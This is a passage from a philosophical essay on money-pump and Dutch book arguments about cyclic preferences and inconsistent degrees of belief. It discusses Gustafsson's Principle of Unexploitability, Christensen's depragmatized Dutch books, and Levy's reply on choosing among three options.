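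So the pie buyer's loss shows something about her preferences that the nobleman's loss doesn't show about his. Whether a cycle is a fault is a separate question. Hedden thinks it is, but for a reason unrelated to swaps. Reasons support preferring one thing to another only if there is more reason to want the first. He holds that "more reason than" is transitive, just as "more than" is. So there can't be more reason to want apple than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. The cycle alone shows that reasons can't support all three preferences, and Hedden takes that to make them irrational.

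This argument gives the symptomatic reading the account it needs of why cyclic preferences are irrational, one that doesn't depend on exploitability. But its main premise, that "more reason than" has to be transitive, is controversial. The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth appears to have a reason for each preference. Someone who thinks that the relevant reasons depend on which two cups are being compared will deny the premise.

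### An endless series of improving offers

Suppose an exploiter offers someone a dollar, then another dollar, and so on without end. She can stop whenever she likes by refusing an offer, and then keeps what she has. But if she accepts every offer in the series, the exploiter takes all the money back and one dollar more. (To fit the whole series into a minute, the exploiter can make the second offer after 30 seconds, the third after 45, and keep halving the wait.)

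At each offer, it seems better to take another dollar than to stop. But if she always takes it, she will have paid a dollar for nothing. Hedden describes a similar puzzle, Satan's Apple, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices. The victim wants most to go to heaven, and second to eat as much of the apple as possible. The victim can safely eat any finite number of slices but will go to hell for eating infinitely many. No single slice makes the difference, so it always seems better to eat the next one.

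It is reasonable to prefer more money to less. If that preference forced a person to pay for what she could have kept for free, the money-pump argument would prove too much, because it would imply that almost everyone is irrational. Gustafsson reports that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think people who can neither bind themselves to a plan nor influence their later choices are required to accept every offer.

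Gustafsson argues that this can't be right for someone who uses backward induction, which means choosing now by first predicting what one would choose later. His argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that rationality requires her to accept every offer.
2. At the first offer, she can then predict that if she accepts it, she will accept all the later ones too.
3. Accepting therefore leaves her a dollar poorer, while refusing leaves her with what she has.
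4. So she ought to refuse the first offer, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof doesn't need a last choice, which is where backward induction usually starts, because it relies only on what would follow at the first offer if accepting every offer were required. Gustafsson uses a more cautious form of the reasoning to show that accepting every offer isn't even permissible. In this form, it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to an outcome worse than any the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first could lead to the loss of a dollar, while refusing it could not.

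The proof doesn't establish when she should stop. She might plan to stop after a million dollars, but when she gets there she will have no more reason to stop than she had a dollar earlier. She might give herself a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at each offer, so that she will eventually stop with probability one. But when the time came to stop, she would be tempted to try again. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should walk away with what she started with, because any other stopping point is arbitrary. This is odd, since it means turning down a free dollar, but at least she hasn't paid the exploiter anything.

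Wherever she stops, she could have had more. The same would be true if someone offered her as many dollars as she cared to name, since she would always have preferred a larger number. Nobody in these situations can avoid missing out on a gain, so Gustafsson condemns only paying an exploiter for what one could have kept.

### The principle that remains

The rule that survives these cases is Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. It applies only to someone who knows what choices lie ahead and has an available plan for turning down all of an exploiter's offers. A plan is available only if the person can follow it intentionally. The principle therefore doesn't apply to the passenger, who doesn't know what lies ahead, or to the spouses, neither of whom has a plan that would turn down both bets. It does apply to the woman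 with the endless series of offers, but she can obey it by stopping at any point.

The nobleman is harder to exclude using the principle alone, since at twenty he prefers keeping his money to making both gifts. In his description of a money pump, Gustafsson assumes that preferences stay the same, but this is not one of the principle's conditions. It is therefore important to check how a person came to follow the losing plan before blaming a particular preference for it.

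Gustafsson considers an objection to the principle that resembles Hedden's worry. A person with cyclic preferences may be unable to make sure she ends up with A, because she can't make her later self refuse the later offers. If so, paying for A-minus may be the best she can do now. Gustafsson accepts that her first choice may be rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure prevents her from securing A. The nobleman can't control his older self either, but in his case the obstacle is a change of mind.

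The principle is also narrower than it may look because it mentions walking away from an exploiter. In Cantwell's scheme, which Gustafsson discusses, someone with cyclic preferences ends up paying for one of the three options when she could have had it for free, whichever option she starts with. But a candidate who arrives with the full professorship might leave with the assistant professorship and a small fee to pay, which she prefers to what she came with. The exploiter might have had to give up something valuable to collect the fee. Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation, and he thinks it looks less irrational than paying for one's own contract.

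### Whether the principle can support the argument

Philosophers have used money pumps to defend much more than acyclicity. Halstead denies that losing in a money pump is any evidence of irrationality. He notes that others have used money pumps to argue that any two options are comparable, and that past choices matter to what a person should choose next. The first claim shows why someone might share his doubts.

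Hedden describes a traveller who has no preference between a diving holiday and a safari, and adding $50 to either wouldn't give her one. The tickets are in separate boxes. She puts $50 in the box with the diving ticket, and is then free to take either box. If she takes the safari, she misses out on $50, because she could have put the money in that box instead. Yet each choice seems reasonable, and many people find important decisions hard in this way.

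The Principle of Unexploitability doesn't apply to the traveller, because she isn't dealing with an exploiter whose offers she could have refused. Her case therefore doesn't refute the principle, but it does support Halstead's doubts about any argument that infers irrational preferences directly from a worse result.

Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, also resists the inference from exploitability to irrationality. He holds that certain cyclic preferences can be reasonable, and asks when a man called George who has them could be money-pumped. George is sensible and well informed enough to use backward induction, so an ordinary pump can't exploit him, but one that Rabinowicz designed can. If George's preferences were reasonable to begin with, the existence of such a pump doesn't obviously make them unreasonable.

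*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) takes up Andreou's criticism of the rule behind the money-pump argument. Many defenders appeal to the rule that it is irrational to end up with one thing when one could have had something one preferred. Someone with cyclic preferences among three jobs breaks this rule by taking any of them, so the exploiter and the trades are a distraction. Worse, the rule begs the question. Nobody with cyclic preferences can follow it when choosing among all the options in the cycle, so anyone who thinks such preferences can be rational has no reason to accept it. Andreou thinks a money-pump argument can start from a less controversial premise.

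The Principle of Unexploitability is a plausible candidate. It forbids only paying an exploiter for what one could have kept, so a person may still take A, B or C when she prefers something else. Someone who defends cyclic preferences can accept the principle without giving up anything, and many do seem to feel that paying the dean $60 is a mistake. The trades are then no longer a distraction, because without them there would be no payment. But since defenders of cyclic preferences can accept the principle, it does little by itself to show that such preferences are irrational. To reach a conclusion about preferences, Gustafsson also has to assume that the victim reasons correctly at each step and that there is no rational luck, and critics can reject either assumption.

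### Offers made together and offers made in turn

The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks that a certain loss can show a person's attitudes to be irrational only if the person faces all the choices at once, and not if the loss comes from a series of bets or trades over time. On this view, we would have to set aside the dean's scheme, along with the stories about the nobleman and the pie buyer.

Rabinowicz replies in *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* that Levi is wrong to distinguish offers made together from offers made in turn, because in both cases a competent person can lose for certain only by deciding about the offers one by one. Suppose a bookie offers someone two bets at once that each look good but together guarantee a loss. If she considers them as a package, she will see the loss and refuse, so she loses only if she decides on each bet separately. The pie buyer loses in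 the same way, and would keep her 30 cents if she made a single decision about all three swaps.

This seems right about what the arguments have in common, and it also helps explain why reasonable people can lose. The spouses decide separately because they are two people, and requiring both signatures on every bet would protect them. The woman facing endless offers could choose a number of dollars and keep to it if she could decide once for the whole series. Only the passenger would lose however carefully she considered everything together, because she lacks information.

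But Rabinowicz's reply also limits what such arguments can prove. He takes money pumps to support only conditional advice to people who decide separately, and he thinks the same of arguments from simultaneous bets. Levi wanted the betting arguments to show that certain attitudes are unconditionally irrational.

### Whether the argument uses two standards

To be instrumentally rational is to choose good means to one's ends, so calling the money pump's victim instrumentally irrational requires a view about what her ends are. Thoma argues that the money pump is convincing only because it relies on two such views. On one view, a person's preferences among complete outcomes, which include everything she cares about, determine her ends. On the other, her ends are the simpler things she desires, such as money, comfort or free time.

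Her example is a tenant choosing among three flats at the same rent:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden flat | 40 square metres | a garden | 5 minutes |
| Skyline flat | 70 square metres | the skyline, a lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Brick-wall flat | 100 square metres | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers the skyline flat to the garden flat because it is bigger and has a better view. She prefers the brick-wall flat to the skyline flat because it is bigger still and has a shorter commute. But she prefers the garden flat to the brick-wall flat because of its view and its very short commute. A rental agency lets her choose the skyline flat over the garden flat and then switch to the brick-wall flat. It then charges her $25 to switch to the garden flat, which she could have had for nothing.

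Thoma thinks it is hard to say what is wrong with this result if the tenant's preferences among outcomes are the only standard. There are four outcomes, counting the garden flat with the fee and without it. The tenant prefers the brick-wall flat to just one of the other three, and the same is true of the garden flat with the fee. Thoma concludes that a rule based only on these preferences can't permit her to choose the brick-wall flat but forbid her to pay the fee. Paying the fee seems foolish because she wants money and has given up $25 without getting anything else she wants.

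But if her simpler desires are the standard, it is no longer clear that she should follow her preferences among the flats at every step. Her desires for space, a view and a short commute may not settle how to rank the flats. She could then keep her $25 by refusing a switch or by ranking the flats differently for a while. Thoma argues that such a person has good reason to give up the cycle only if she also wants her choices to be stable over time and across situations. Many people probably want this, but instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

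Thoma overstates the problem with preferences among outcomes. Gustafsson describes a rule that uses only these preferences and still excludes paying the fee. Under this rule, a person should not choose an option if she prefers some other available option both to it and to everything she ranks below it. The tenant ranks only the brick-wall flat below the garden flat with the fee, and she prefers the free garden flat to both. So the rule forbids paying the fee when the free garden flat is available, but it still allows her to choose the brick-wall flat. The rule doesn't protect her from the agency, though, because the free garden flat is gone by the time of the last offer.

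In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma raises a related objection to arguments that use a series of choices to defend expected utility theory's rules about gambles. As Gustafsson presents Thoma's objection, backward induction makes sense if a person aims at each moment to get what she then most prefers among the results still open to her. Comparing her whole course of action with the alternatives makes sense if she aims to do well by her preferences among the results that were open at the start. Neither aim supports both steps, and the two aims can conflict for someone who violates the rules about gambles.

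Gustafsson answers that people can be subject to both standards. The standards never conflict for anyone who follows expected utility theory, so if a person's preferences force her to violate one of them, the argument has shown that her preferences are irrational. This reply works only if both standards are plausible apart from their use against cycles, since a conflict might instead mean that one standard is mistaken. The standard that refers back to the start is more doubtful, but it seems reasonable for the tenant. Her preferences haven't changed, so she still agrees with her earlier self that the garden flat was better without the fee. It is harder to hold the nobleman to that standard, because at sixty he no longer wants what he wanted at twenty.

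## The bettor with inconsistent odds: loss as a sign of a contradiction

Reasonable people can also lose for certain, so anyone who treats the first candidate's $60 loss as a symptom has to say what it is a symptom of. Philosophers first worked out an answer for beliefs, where a certain loss seems to reveal a contradiction. It is less clear that this answer carries over to preferences.

### A Dutch book in two bets

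People believe some things more firmly than others, and many philosophers think the laws of probability govern these degrees of belief much as logic governs outright beliefs. These laws imply that P can't be more probable than "P or Q", because "P or Q" is true whenever P is.

Suppose a woman at a racecourse is 60 per cent confident that a horse called Stewball will win, but only 50 per cent confident that either Stewball or another horse, Molly, will win. A ticket on a claim pays $100 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. By her degrees of belief, a fair price is $60 for a ticket on Stewball winning and $50 for a ticket on Stewball or Molly winning, and she will buy or sell at those prices. A bookie sells her the Stewball ticket for $60 and buys the other ticket from her for $50, so she has to pay the bookie $100 if either horse wins.

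| Winner | Stewball ticket, bought for $60 | Either-horse ticket, sold for $50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewball | +$40 | −$50 | −$10 |
| Molly | −$60 | −$50 | −$110 |
| Another horse | −$60 | +$50 | −$10 |

The bettor loses at least $10 whichever horse wins, and the bookie doesn't need to know anything about horses to arrange this. Anyone can see her mistake before the race, because she has paid $10 to exchange a ticket for a worse one. The ticket she sold pays out whenever the ticket she bought does, and also if Molly wins.

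The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch book arguments gives a recipe of this kind for each way of breaking the laws of probability. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, which is roughly that if a person's odds obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those odds can guarantee a loss. So bets with one person at one time can guarantee that person a loss exactly when their odds break the laws. The losses of the boat passenger and the married couple do not show that anyone's odds break the laws.

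### One arrangement, two prices

Frank Ramsey mentioned such books only in passing, in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He said that the choices of a person with inconsistent degrees of belief would depend on how the options were presented, and he called this "absurd". He then added that a cunning bettor could take the person's money. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, treats the bettor as a "dramatic device" and the possible loss as a symptom of something deeper.

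In his own example, the victim is a bookie. The bookie puts a value of one ounce on a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, and the same value on a matching contract for Molly. But he puts a value of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces and sell him back the combined one for four. Since only one horse can win, the two separate contracts together pay the same as the combined one. The bookie has put two prices on one arrangement, depending on whether he thinks of it as a pair of contracts or a single one.

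The woman at the racecourse makes a similar mistake. An either-horse ticket is the same as a Stewball ticket plus a Molly ticket. She values it at $50 when it is described as an either-horse ticket, but when it is described as a pair, it contains one ticket that she values at $60 and another that can never cost her anything.

Skyrms separates this fault from the question of which odds are profitable for a bookie to post. A bookie might know that his only customer will respond to inconsistent odds by taking the wrong side of each bet in the Dutch book and losing gold to him. Posting inconsistent odds would then be profitable, but he would still be pricing one arrangement in two ways.

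David Lewis stated the idea in its most general form. Anyone open to a Dutch book, he said, has two contradictory opinions about the expected value of one transaction, and holding contradictory opinions is irrational whether or not it is risky. He applied this even to bets that a person makes at different times. Skyrms gives the core of Lewis's argument, which concerns how people should change their minds when they learn something. The following numbers illustrate it:

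1. A diner is 50 per cent confident that there will be sausages tonight, and 90 per cent confident of red wine if there are sausages. But she plans to be only 60 per cent confident of red wine once she learns that there are sausages.
2. A bookie sells her a $100 ticket on red wine for $90, and promises a refund if there are no sausages.
3. If there are sausages, he buys the ticket back for $60, which by then she thinks is fair. She has lost $30.
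4. He also makes an even bet with her in which she wins $15 if there are sausages and loses $15 if there are none. She is now $15 poorer either way.

The diner puts two prices on a bet on red wine that depends on there being sausages, $90 if she bets today and $60 if she waits until she knows whether there are sausages. Today she already has both her present opinions and her plan for revising them, so she isn't merely disagreeing with a later self, which might be no more inconsistent than disagreeing with a spouse. Christensen quotes Armendt as saying that the argument targets this commitment to a plan, so the diner's case differs from that of someone whose opinions will simply drift.

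Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency". A person has it when they evaluate the same thing in two different ways at once and both evaluations guide their choices. Armendt says that the rule against such inconsistency doesn't depend on its usefulness. A big enough reward for being inconsistent might outweigh the rule, but that would show only that a rational choice can lead to an irrational belief. This is a natural response to the case of the eccentric donor who pays people $100 for having cyclic preferences. Armendt also allows that the fault may be minor, and that a person can have it without being confused or blameworthy.

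A sure loss does not always show that a bettor's judgments are inconsistent. Suppose someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved is only 90 per cent confident that it is true. They will accept $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if the theorem is true, so they are certain to lose $10. But as the Stanford entry observes, on some views of what propositions are, this person need not have made two judgments about the same proposition. Their one judgment may be sensible given what they know.

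### Whether the fault is in the beliefs

Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the other founder of the argument, set out to define degrees of belief in terms of preferences, such as preferences among bets. If they are right, the racegoer's fault lies fundamentally in her preferences. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, finds this hard to believe because her mistake seems to be about horses.

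He asks us to imagine beings who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If some of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", there would surely be something wrong with their beliefs. It would be a stretch to say the problem was the inconsistent preferences they would have if they ever wanted anything.

Christensen also considers the view that a belief is partly constituted by what it normally causes. On this view, being confident of P might partly consist in being willing to pay for a ticket on P, but it would also partly consist in being confident of "P or Q". Anyone who thinks the laws of probability are worth defending must admit that someone can be confident of P without being confident of "P or Q", because otherwise nobody could break the law linking the two. Christensen sees no reason to think it is any harder to be confident of P without being willing to pay for the ticket.

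Christensen proposes instead that degrees of belief "sanction" certain odds as fair. Someone who is two-thirds confident of P should, other things being equal, judge it fair to stake $200 against $100 on P. They need not accept the bet, because they may dislike risk or have more use for the first $100 than for the second. The belief justifies an opinion about the odds but is not itself a willingness to bet. If a single set of beliefs sanctions odds that anyone could exploit without knowing how the world is, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. Christensen presents this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

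Patrick Maher replied in 1997 that such "depragmatized" arguments, by Christensen and others, are not cogent, partly because they beg the question against people who reject the laws of probability. For example, someone might think that confidence in "P or Q" need not equal the sum of confidence in P and confidence in Q, even when P and Q can't both be true. They would have little reason to agree that two fair bets are always fair when taken together. Without that assumption, Christensen can't get from fair bets to a defective set of odds.

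Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. Fair bets do combine for them, and he argued that if inconsistent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone. The Stanford entry objects that beliefs sanction bets only together with what the person wants, so the defect might lie in the combination. This seems right about the official argument, although it is hard to think of desires that would make it sensible to be more confident that Stewball will win than that Stewball or Molly will.

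Maher preferred to argue from a representation theorem. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as having degrees of belief that follow the laws of probability. But Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that this approach also depends on connecting beliefs to preferences. The approach is of even less use to a critic of cyclic preferences, because the axioms normally include transitivity.

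### The bookie who gives money away

The racegoer's odds also allow someone to guarantee her a profit. A generous bookie could buy the Stewball ticket from her for $60 and sell her the either-horse ticket for $50. She would then gain $110 if Molly won and $10 otherwise. Alan Hájek generalized this into a theorem that mirrors the one about guaranteed losses: some set of bets at a person's odds guarantees them a gain if and only if those odds break the laws of probability. One could apparently argue from this that everyone ought to break the laws.

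His remedy, which the Stanford entry describes, is to include favourable bets as well as fair ones. People who think $60 is a fair price for a ticket will also buy it for less. Suppose someone with consistent odds is 60 per cent confident that Stewball will win and 40 per cent confident that he will lose. If they buy a ticket on his winning for $50 and a ticket on his losing for $30, they will spend $80 and collect $100 whether he wins or loses. Everyone can therefore make a sure gain.

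Only people who break the laws of probability can face a sure loss from bets they consider fair or favourable. If someone obeys the laws, each of these bets has an expected value of zero or more by their own probabilities. So does any set of them, because the expected value of a set is the sum of the expected values of its bets. A set that was certain to lose money would have a negative expected value, so it can't be made up of such bets.

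Money pumps also have a mirror image, in which cyclic preferences lead to a gain. Mr. S., the man choosing among three academic posts, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose that $300 is always enough to make up for moving to a post he likes less. A benefactor could pay him $300 for each move from A to B, B to C and C back to A, leaving him with his original contract and $900. But someone who preferred A to B, B to C and A to C could also gain from this round trip, by taking $300 for each of the first two moves and nothing for the last. Hájek's remedy therefore seems to work here as well, because only cyclic preferences allow a round trip in which every step looks like an improvement but the result is a loss.

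The possibility of a generous bookie matters most to the pragmatic reading, because possible gains might offset possible losses. On the symptomatic reading, the generous bookie reveals the same fault as the greedy one, since both rely on the racegoer's willingness to price the worse ticket above the better one.

### Three gains that come to nothing

When the argument is about preferences, a defender of the symptomatic reading can skip the step that gave Christensen the most trouble, which was tracing a fault in beliefs back to preferences. Mr. S. may have no mistaken opinions about the three posts. If something is wrong, it is his ranking of them, and that ranking also leads him to accept the dean's offers.

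But Mr. S. also has to value something in two ways, as the bookie valued the gold contracts. The obvious candidate is the whole round trip. It consists of three improvements, each worth at least $20 to him, but it leaves him with the contract he already had, and he would pay nothing for that. So he seems to value the same transaction at $60 or more when it is described step by step and at nothing when it is described as a whole.

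Mr. S. put a value on each swap, but he never valued the round trip at $60. Someone else got that figure by adding up his values for the swaps. Frederic Schick (1986) denied that one may add values this way, and he made the same objection to Dutch books and money pumps. The value of several things together need not equal the sum of their separate values, so a person can value the whole at something other than that sum without contradiction.

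In Armendt's example, a man has $2. The bus home costs $1, but he would rather take a cab, which costs $6. He is willing to bet $1 that a die will show a six, for a chance to win $6, and he would take the same bet on a five. But he won't take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. There is nothing wrong with his accepting either bet alone but refusing the pair.

Defenders of Dutch book arguments reply that dollars are a poor measure of what this man has at stake. Skyrms accepts that goods interact, so a sow and a boar may be worth more together than separately. But he distinguishes combining goods from combining amounts of value. A quart of water mixed with a quart of alcohol doesn't make two quarts of liquid, and nobody takes that as a counterexample to arithmetic. If the payoffs are amounts of value that already take account of the walk home or the chance of piglets,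 they add up by definition.

This reply is less useful against Mr. S. Skyrms measures value by assigning zero to the worst payoff and one to the best, then placing everything else between them by asking which gambles the person finds equally good. But none of the three posts is best or worst for Mr. S., because for each one there is another he prefers and another he likes less. So the scale that is supposed to answer Schick can't be set up for someone with cyclic preferences unless we first assume that they ought not to have them.

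Schick's objection is easier to answer if one avoids measuring how much anything is worth. To fault the racegoer, one need only assume that adding a free Molly ticket to a Stewball ticket doesn't make the pair worth less than the Stewball ticket alone. The value of two tickets need not be the sum of their separate values. Similarly, the charge against Mr. S. requires only that three improvements in a row must leave him better off. The three swaps need not be worth exactly $60 to him.

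The man with the bus fare likes the second bet less once he has made the first. If Mr. S. were like him, he might not want the last swap after making the first two. But then he wouldn't prefer A with $60 gone to B with $40 gone, so his preferences among complete outcomes wouldn't form the cycle that the dean needs. Schick's point may show that fewer people have such cycles than a simple story about job titles suggests, but it doesn't help someone who finds every step an improvement even counting all the earlier payments.

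Armendt also points out that a money pump more obviously takes time than a Dutch book does. A person might change between swaps, or begin to see the swaps differently. He suggests treating the money pump as an illustration that assumes the preferences stay the same. Hedden's pie buyer shows that the swaps can also come all at once. Someone could print her three swaps on an order form with a box beside each. For each box, she would rather tick it whatever she does with the other two, so she ticks all three and still loses her 30 cents.

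### Whether this is only acyclicity again

So the argument amounts to the claim that a series of improvements must leave a person better off. Suppose that someone who makes several swaps, each for an option they prefer, must also prefer where they end up to where they started. Then, because nobody strictly prefers a thing to itself, strict preferences can't run in a circle.

A critic can say that this assumes what it was meant to show. For two swaps, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, which defenders of cyclic preferences deny. Calling Mr. S. "inconsistent" would then mean only that his preferences are cyclic, which was already known.

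Citing Ramsey does not help here. In a passage that Christensen quotes, Ramsey includes transitivity among the laws of preference that inconsistent beliefs would violate. He could assume transitivity because he was arguing about beliefs, but someone arguing for acyclicity cannot.

The best answer is to start from a wider principle, that whether an exchange is worth making shouldn't depend on how someone words it or divides it up. The principle applies to Mr. S. because his two moves from C to B and from B to A amount to a single move from C to A:

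| Exchange | What changes | What Mr. S. prefers |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | One rank higher, $500 less | To make it |
| B for A | One rank higher, $500 less | To make it |
| C for A, in one step | Two ranks higher, $1,000 less | To refuse it |

He values the exchange of $1,000 in salary for two academic ranks in two ways, favouring it when it comes in two halves and opposing it when it comes whole. This is close to what Ramsey found absurd, and one can describe it without mentioning fees, deans or a return to the starting point.

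The principle does imply acyclicity, as any premise strong enough for the purpose must. But people can have reasons to accept it that have nothing to do with cycles. It explains what is wrong with the bookie who priced one gold contract at both two ounces and four, and with a patient who agrees to an operation that 90 per cent of people survive but refuses one that kills 10 per cent. Someone who found the principle plausible in those cases would learn something by discovering that it also rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Armendt similarly defends the rule against having a divided mind, and remarks that nobody can prove a strong conclusion while assuming nothing.

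The principle also helps locate a possible mistake in particular cycles. The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth gives no weight to losing the sweetness of two sugar lumps one lump at a time, but a great deal to getting both lumps back at once.

But a defender of cyclic preferences can also use this example to reply. The drinker isn't miscounting, since neither of the smaller changes affects the taste. Mr. S. might similarly say that a $500 cut wouldn't change how he lives, but a $1,000 cut would mean moving house. If that's true, dividing the exchange changes more than its wording, because comparing A with C involves different considerations from the two smaller comparisons.

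Someone who thinks the cycle is a fault can answer that Mr. S. will have to move house anyway if he takes both cuts. This would show that he ought to look ahead when considering the first cut, but not that his three rankings contradict one another, because each may be right about the two posts it compares.

The analogy with bets is weakest here. The woman at the racecourse puts a price on each ticket, and two different prices for one ticket can't both be right. Mr. S. only ranks posts in pairs, and he never ranks the same pair in two different ways. We find two valuations of the move from C to A only if we treat his approval of the two halves of the move as approval of the whole. That is reasonable if each post has the same value to him whatever he compares it with. People who think a post's value depends partly on the alternative will reject this inference, but they can still agree that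 nobody should put two prices on one ticket.

By analogy with logical inconsistency, Mahtani argues in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that people are incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. A racegoer who prices a bet on "Stewball wins" above a bet on "Stewball or Molly wins" is incoherent in this sense, because she would still lose if any other two claims replaced "Stewball wins" and "Molly wins".

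One can try something similar with cyclic preferences. If A, B and C are replaced with any other options, the circle remains, and the pump still works if someone can trade them. But the sentences that describe the circle don't contradict each other merely because of their form, since they are true of rock, paper and scissors if "is preferred to" is replaced with "beats". Any contradiction has to come from what it is to prefer one thing to another. One way to look for it is to ask how Mr. S. could use his preferences to choose among all three posts at once.

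## One choice among three jobs, with nobody trading

Suppose the department head gives Mr. S. all three contracts and asks him to sign one, with no swaps or fees. Mr. S. still has a problem, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have one of the others.

| Job he takes | Job he would rather have | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A: full professor, $5,000 | C: assistant professor, $6,000 | $1,000 more outweighs two ranks |
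| B: associate professor, $5,500 | A: full professor, $5,000 | One rank outweighs $500 |
| C: assistant professor, $6,000 | B: associate professor, $5,500 | One rank outweighs $500 |

Davidson and colleagues raised this problem before they introduced bribes. They considered a choice rational if the person prefers no other option to the one chosen. If several options tie for the top, any of them will do. They allowed that Mr. S. might have a good reason for each comparison, but thought that his reasons could never be good enough to justify all three preferences together.

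The scene with the bribes comes next and may not have been meant as a separate argument. Gustafsson proposed in 2013 that it only illustrates that Mr. S. would regret choosing any of the three jobs. The scene fits this reading because it ends before the last swap, so Mr. S. never gets back to the assistant post he began with. Gustafsson also points to an earlier statement of the single-choice argument, by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1964.

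### An argument without an exploiter

Gustafsson's 2013 paper uses the single choice to replace the money pump. If the trouble with the pump's victim is that he chooses against his own preferences, there is no need for a series of trades to bring that out:

1. Mr. S. has to take exactly one of the three jobs.
2. Whichever he takes, he prefers another of the three.
3. It is irrational to choose an option when one prefers another that is available.
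4. So his preferences make it impossible for him to choose rationally.

This argument assumes much less than the money pump does. It doesn't require Mr. S. to be willing to pay for what he prefers, or to keep the same preferences through a series of swaps. Critics of the pump often say that the victim could catch on halfway through or decide beforehand to stop trading, but these objections don't apply here because Mr. S. makes a single choice and never trades. If the argument works, it describes the fault in cyclic preferences without mentioning loss, as the symptomatic reading requires.

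The drawback of the single-choice argument is that nothing obviously bad happens to Mr. S. If he ends up with a full professorship at $5,000, for example, his only complaint is that he would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000. He doesn't end up with A-minus when he could have had A. The third step is also the kind of rule that Andreou criticized as begging the question. Gustafsson later became more cautious. His 2022 book mentions the argument only in a footnote, which says that regretting any choice "may be a sign of irrationality", and he bases his case on people paying for what they could have kept.

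### Whether a single choice can involve a cycle

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, agrees that the bribes are only an illustration but denies that a single choice can replace them. Suppose Mr. S. signs contract A when B and C are also available, and this is the only choice anyone has seen him make. According to the theory of revealed preference, people's choices reveal what they prefer, so A must be the job he most prefers. He could have a cycle only if he had made earlier choices between pairs of jobs. But then the story contains several choices at different times, which Gustafsson wanted to avoid.

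Piper relies here on the theory of revealed preference, and says that Davidson and his co-authors certainly didn't reject it. But they favored treating preferences as lasting dispositions, partly because nobody could establish how a person ranked more than two options if preferences were simply particular choices. On their view, Mr. S. can have all three preferences before he chooses anything, just as someone can be quick to anger and quick to forgive before anyone provokes them.

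Piper's objection does raise a harder question, though. Someone may be disposed to take contract C when the only alternative is A, but it isn't obvious that this disposition still applies when all three contracts are available.

### From two options to three

Levy's reply centres on this worry. Gustafsson had already considered a version of it, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's restriction of preference to choices between pairs. If preferences concern only pairs, perhaps nobody can know what Mr. S. would do with three jobs to choose from. Gustafsson answered that nobody needs to know, because we can stipulate that Mr. S. has to take one of the jobs, and whichever he takes, he will prefer another.

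According to Levy, this stipulation ensures that Mr. S. will take a job but doesn't determine what he prefers when he can choose among all three. Anyone who says he is bound to choose badly must judge his choice by his preferences between pairs, and so must assume that those preferences still hold when all three jobs are available. Arrow's restriction puts that assumption in doubt.

Levy uses an example from John Broome to show that they need not carry over. Maurice can visit Rome, stay at home or go mountaineering in the Alps. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to home, and home to Rome, which looks like a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home would seem cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, whereas choosing Rome over mountaineering would seem cultured.

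When Maurice can do any of the three, he has no trouble choosing. Staying at home would again seem cowardly, because he could have gone mountaineering. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he goes to Rome and is happy with his choice, even though he would have stayed at home if Rome had been the only alternative.

Gustafsson's argument would work if nobody could sensibly choose like this. Levy says that it relies on the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, under which someone who chooses one option over another in any situation may never choose the second when the first is available. He adds that a weaker principle would probably be enough, namely that an option worth choosing from a set is still worth choosing after other options are removed. Maurice violates both. If the mountaineering trip is cancelled, he switches from Rome to staying at home, although he would not have gone mountaineering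 anyway. But he can explain the switch, since staying at home is no longer cowardly.

### How finely to describe the options

A defender of Gustafsson can reply that Maurice never had cyclic preferences. Like the lecturer who didn't want to be timid, he can treat staying where he is as two different options, depending on what else he could have done. So his easy choice among the three doesn't show that someone with a real cycle could choose as easily.

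Levy accepts that this may well be right about Maurice, but he follows Broome in arguing that it can't be the answer to every case. Mr. S. could say that being an assistant professor rather than a full professor is a different option from being an assistant professor rather than an associate professor, and his cycle would disappear too. If people could redescribe every apparent cycle in this way, acyclicity would be an empty requirement, because nobody could violate it.

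Davidson and his co-authors came close to this difficulty when they defended transitivity. They suggested that when a person's valuations change over time, the same thing at two different times should be treated as two different alternatives, and they said that many other apparent objections could be handled similarly. They needed some limit on such redescriptions to have any case against Mr. S.

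There must therefore be cases in which it is irrational to care about which option one turned down, and Levy considers one of them. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the only difference between the two appearances of C is that choosing it means giving up B in one case and A in the other. Rationality requires this person to treat the two as equivalent, so the preferences really are cyclic. But if all three options are available, choosing C means giving up both A and B, and Levy thinks the person may then regard C differently. They could choose A without regret, because they prefer C to A only when B is unavailable.

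This is the least convincing step in Levy's reply. He has just granted that it is irrational for Mr. S. to care whether the option he gave up was A or B, so it is hard to see why it would be reasonable for him to care that he gave up both. As an assistant professor, Mr. S. would have the same title and salary whether he had chosen from two contracts or three.

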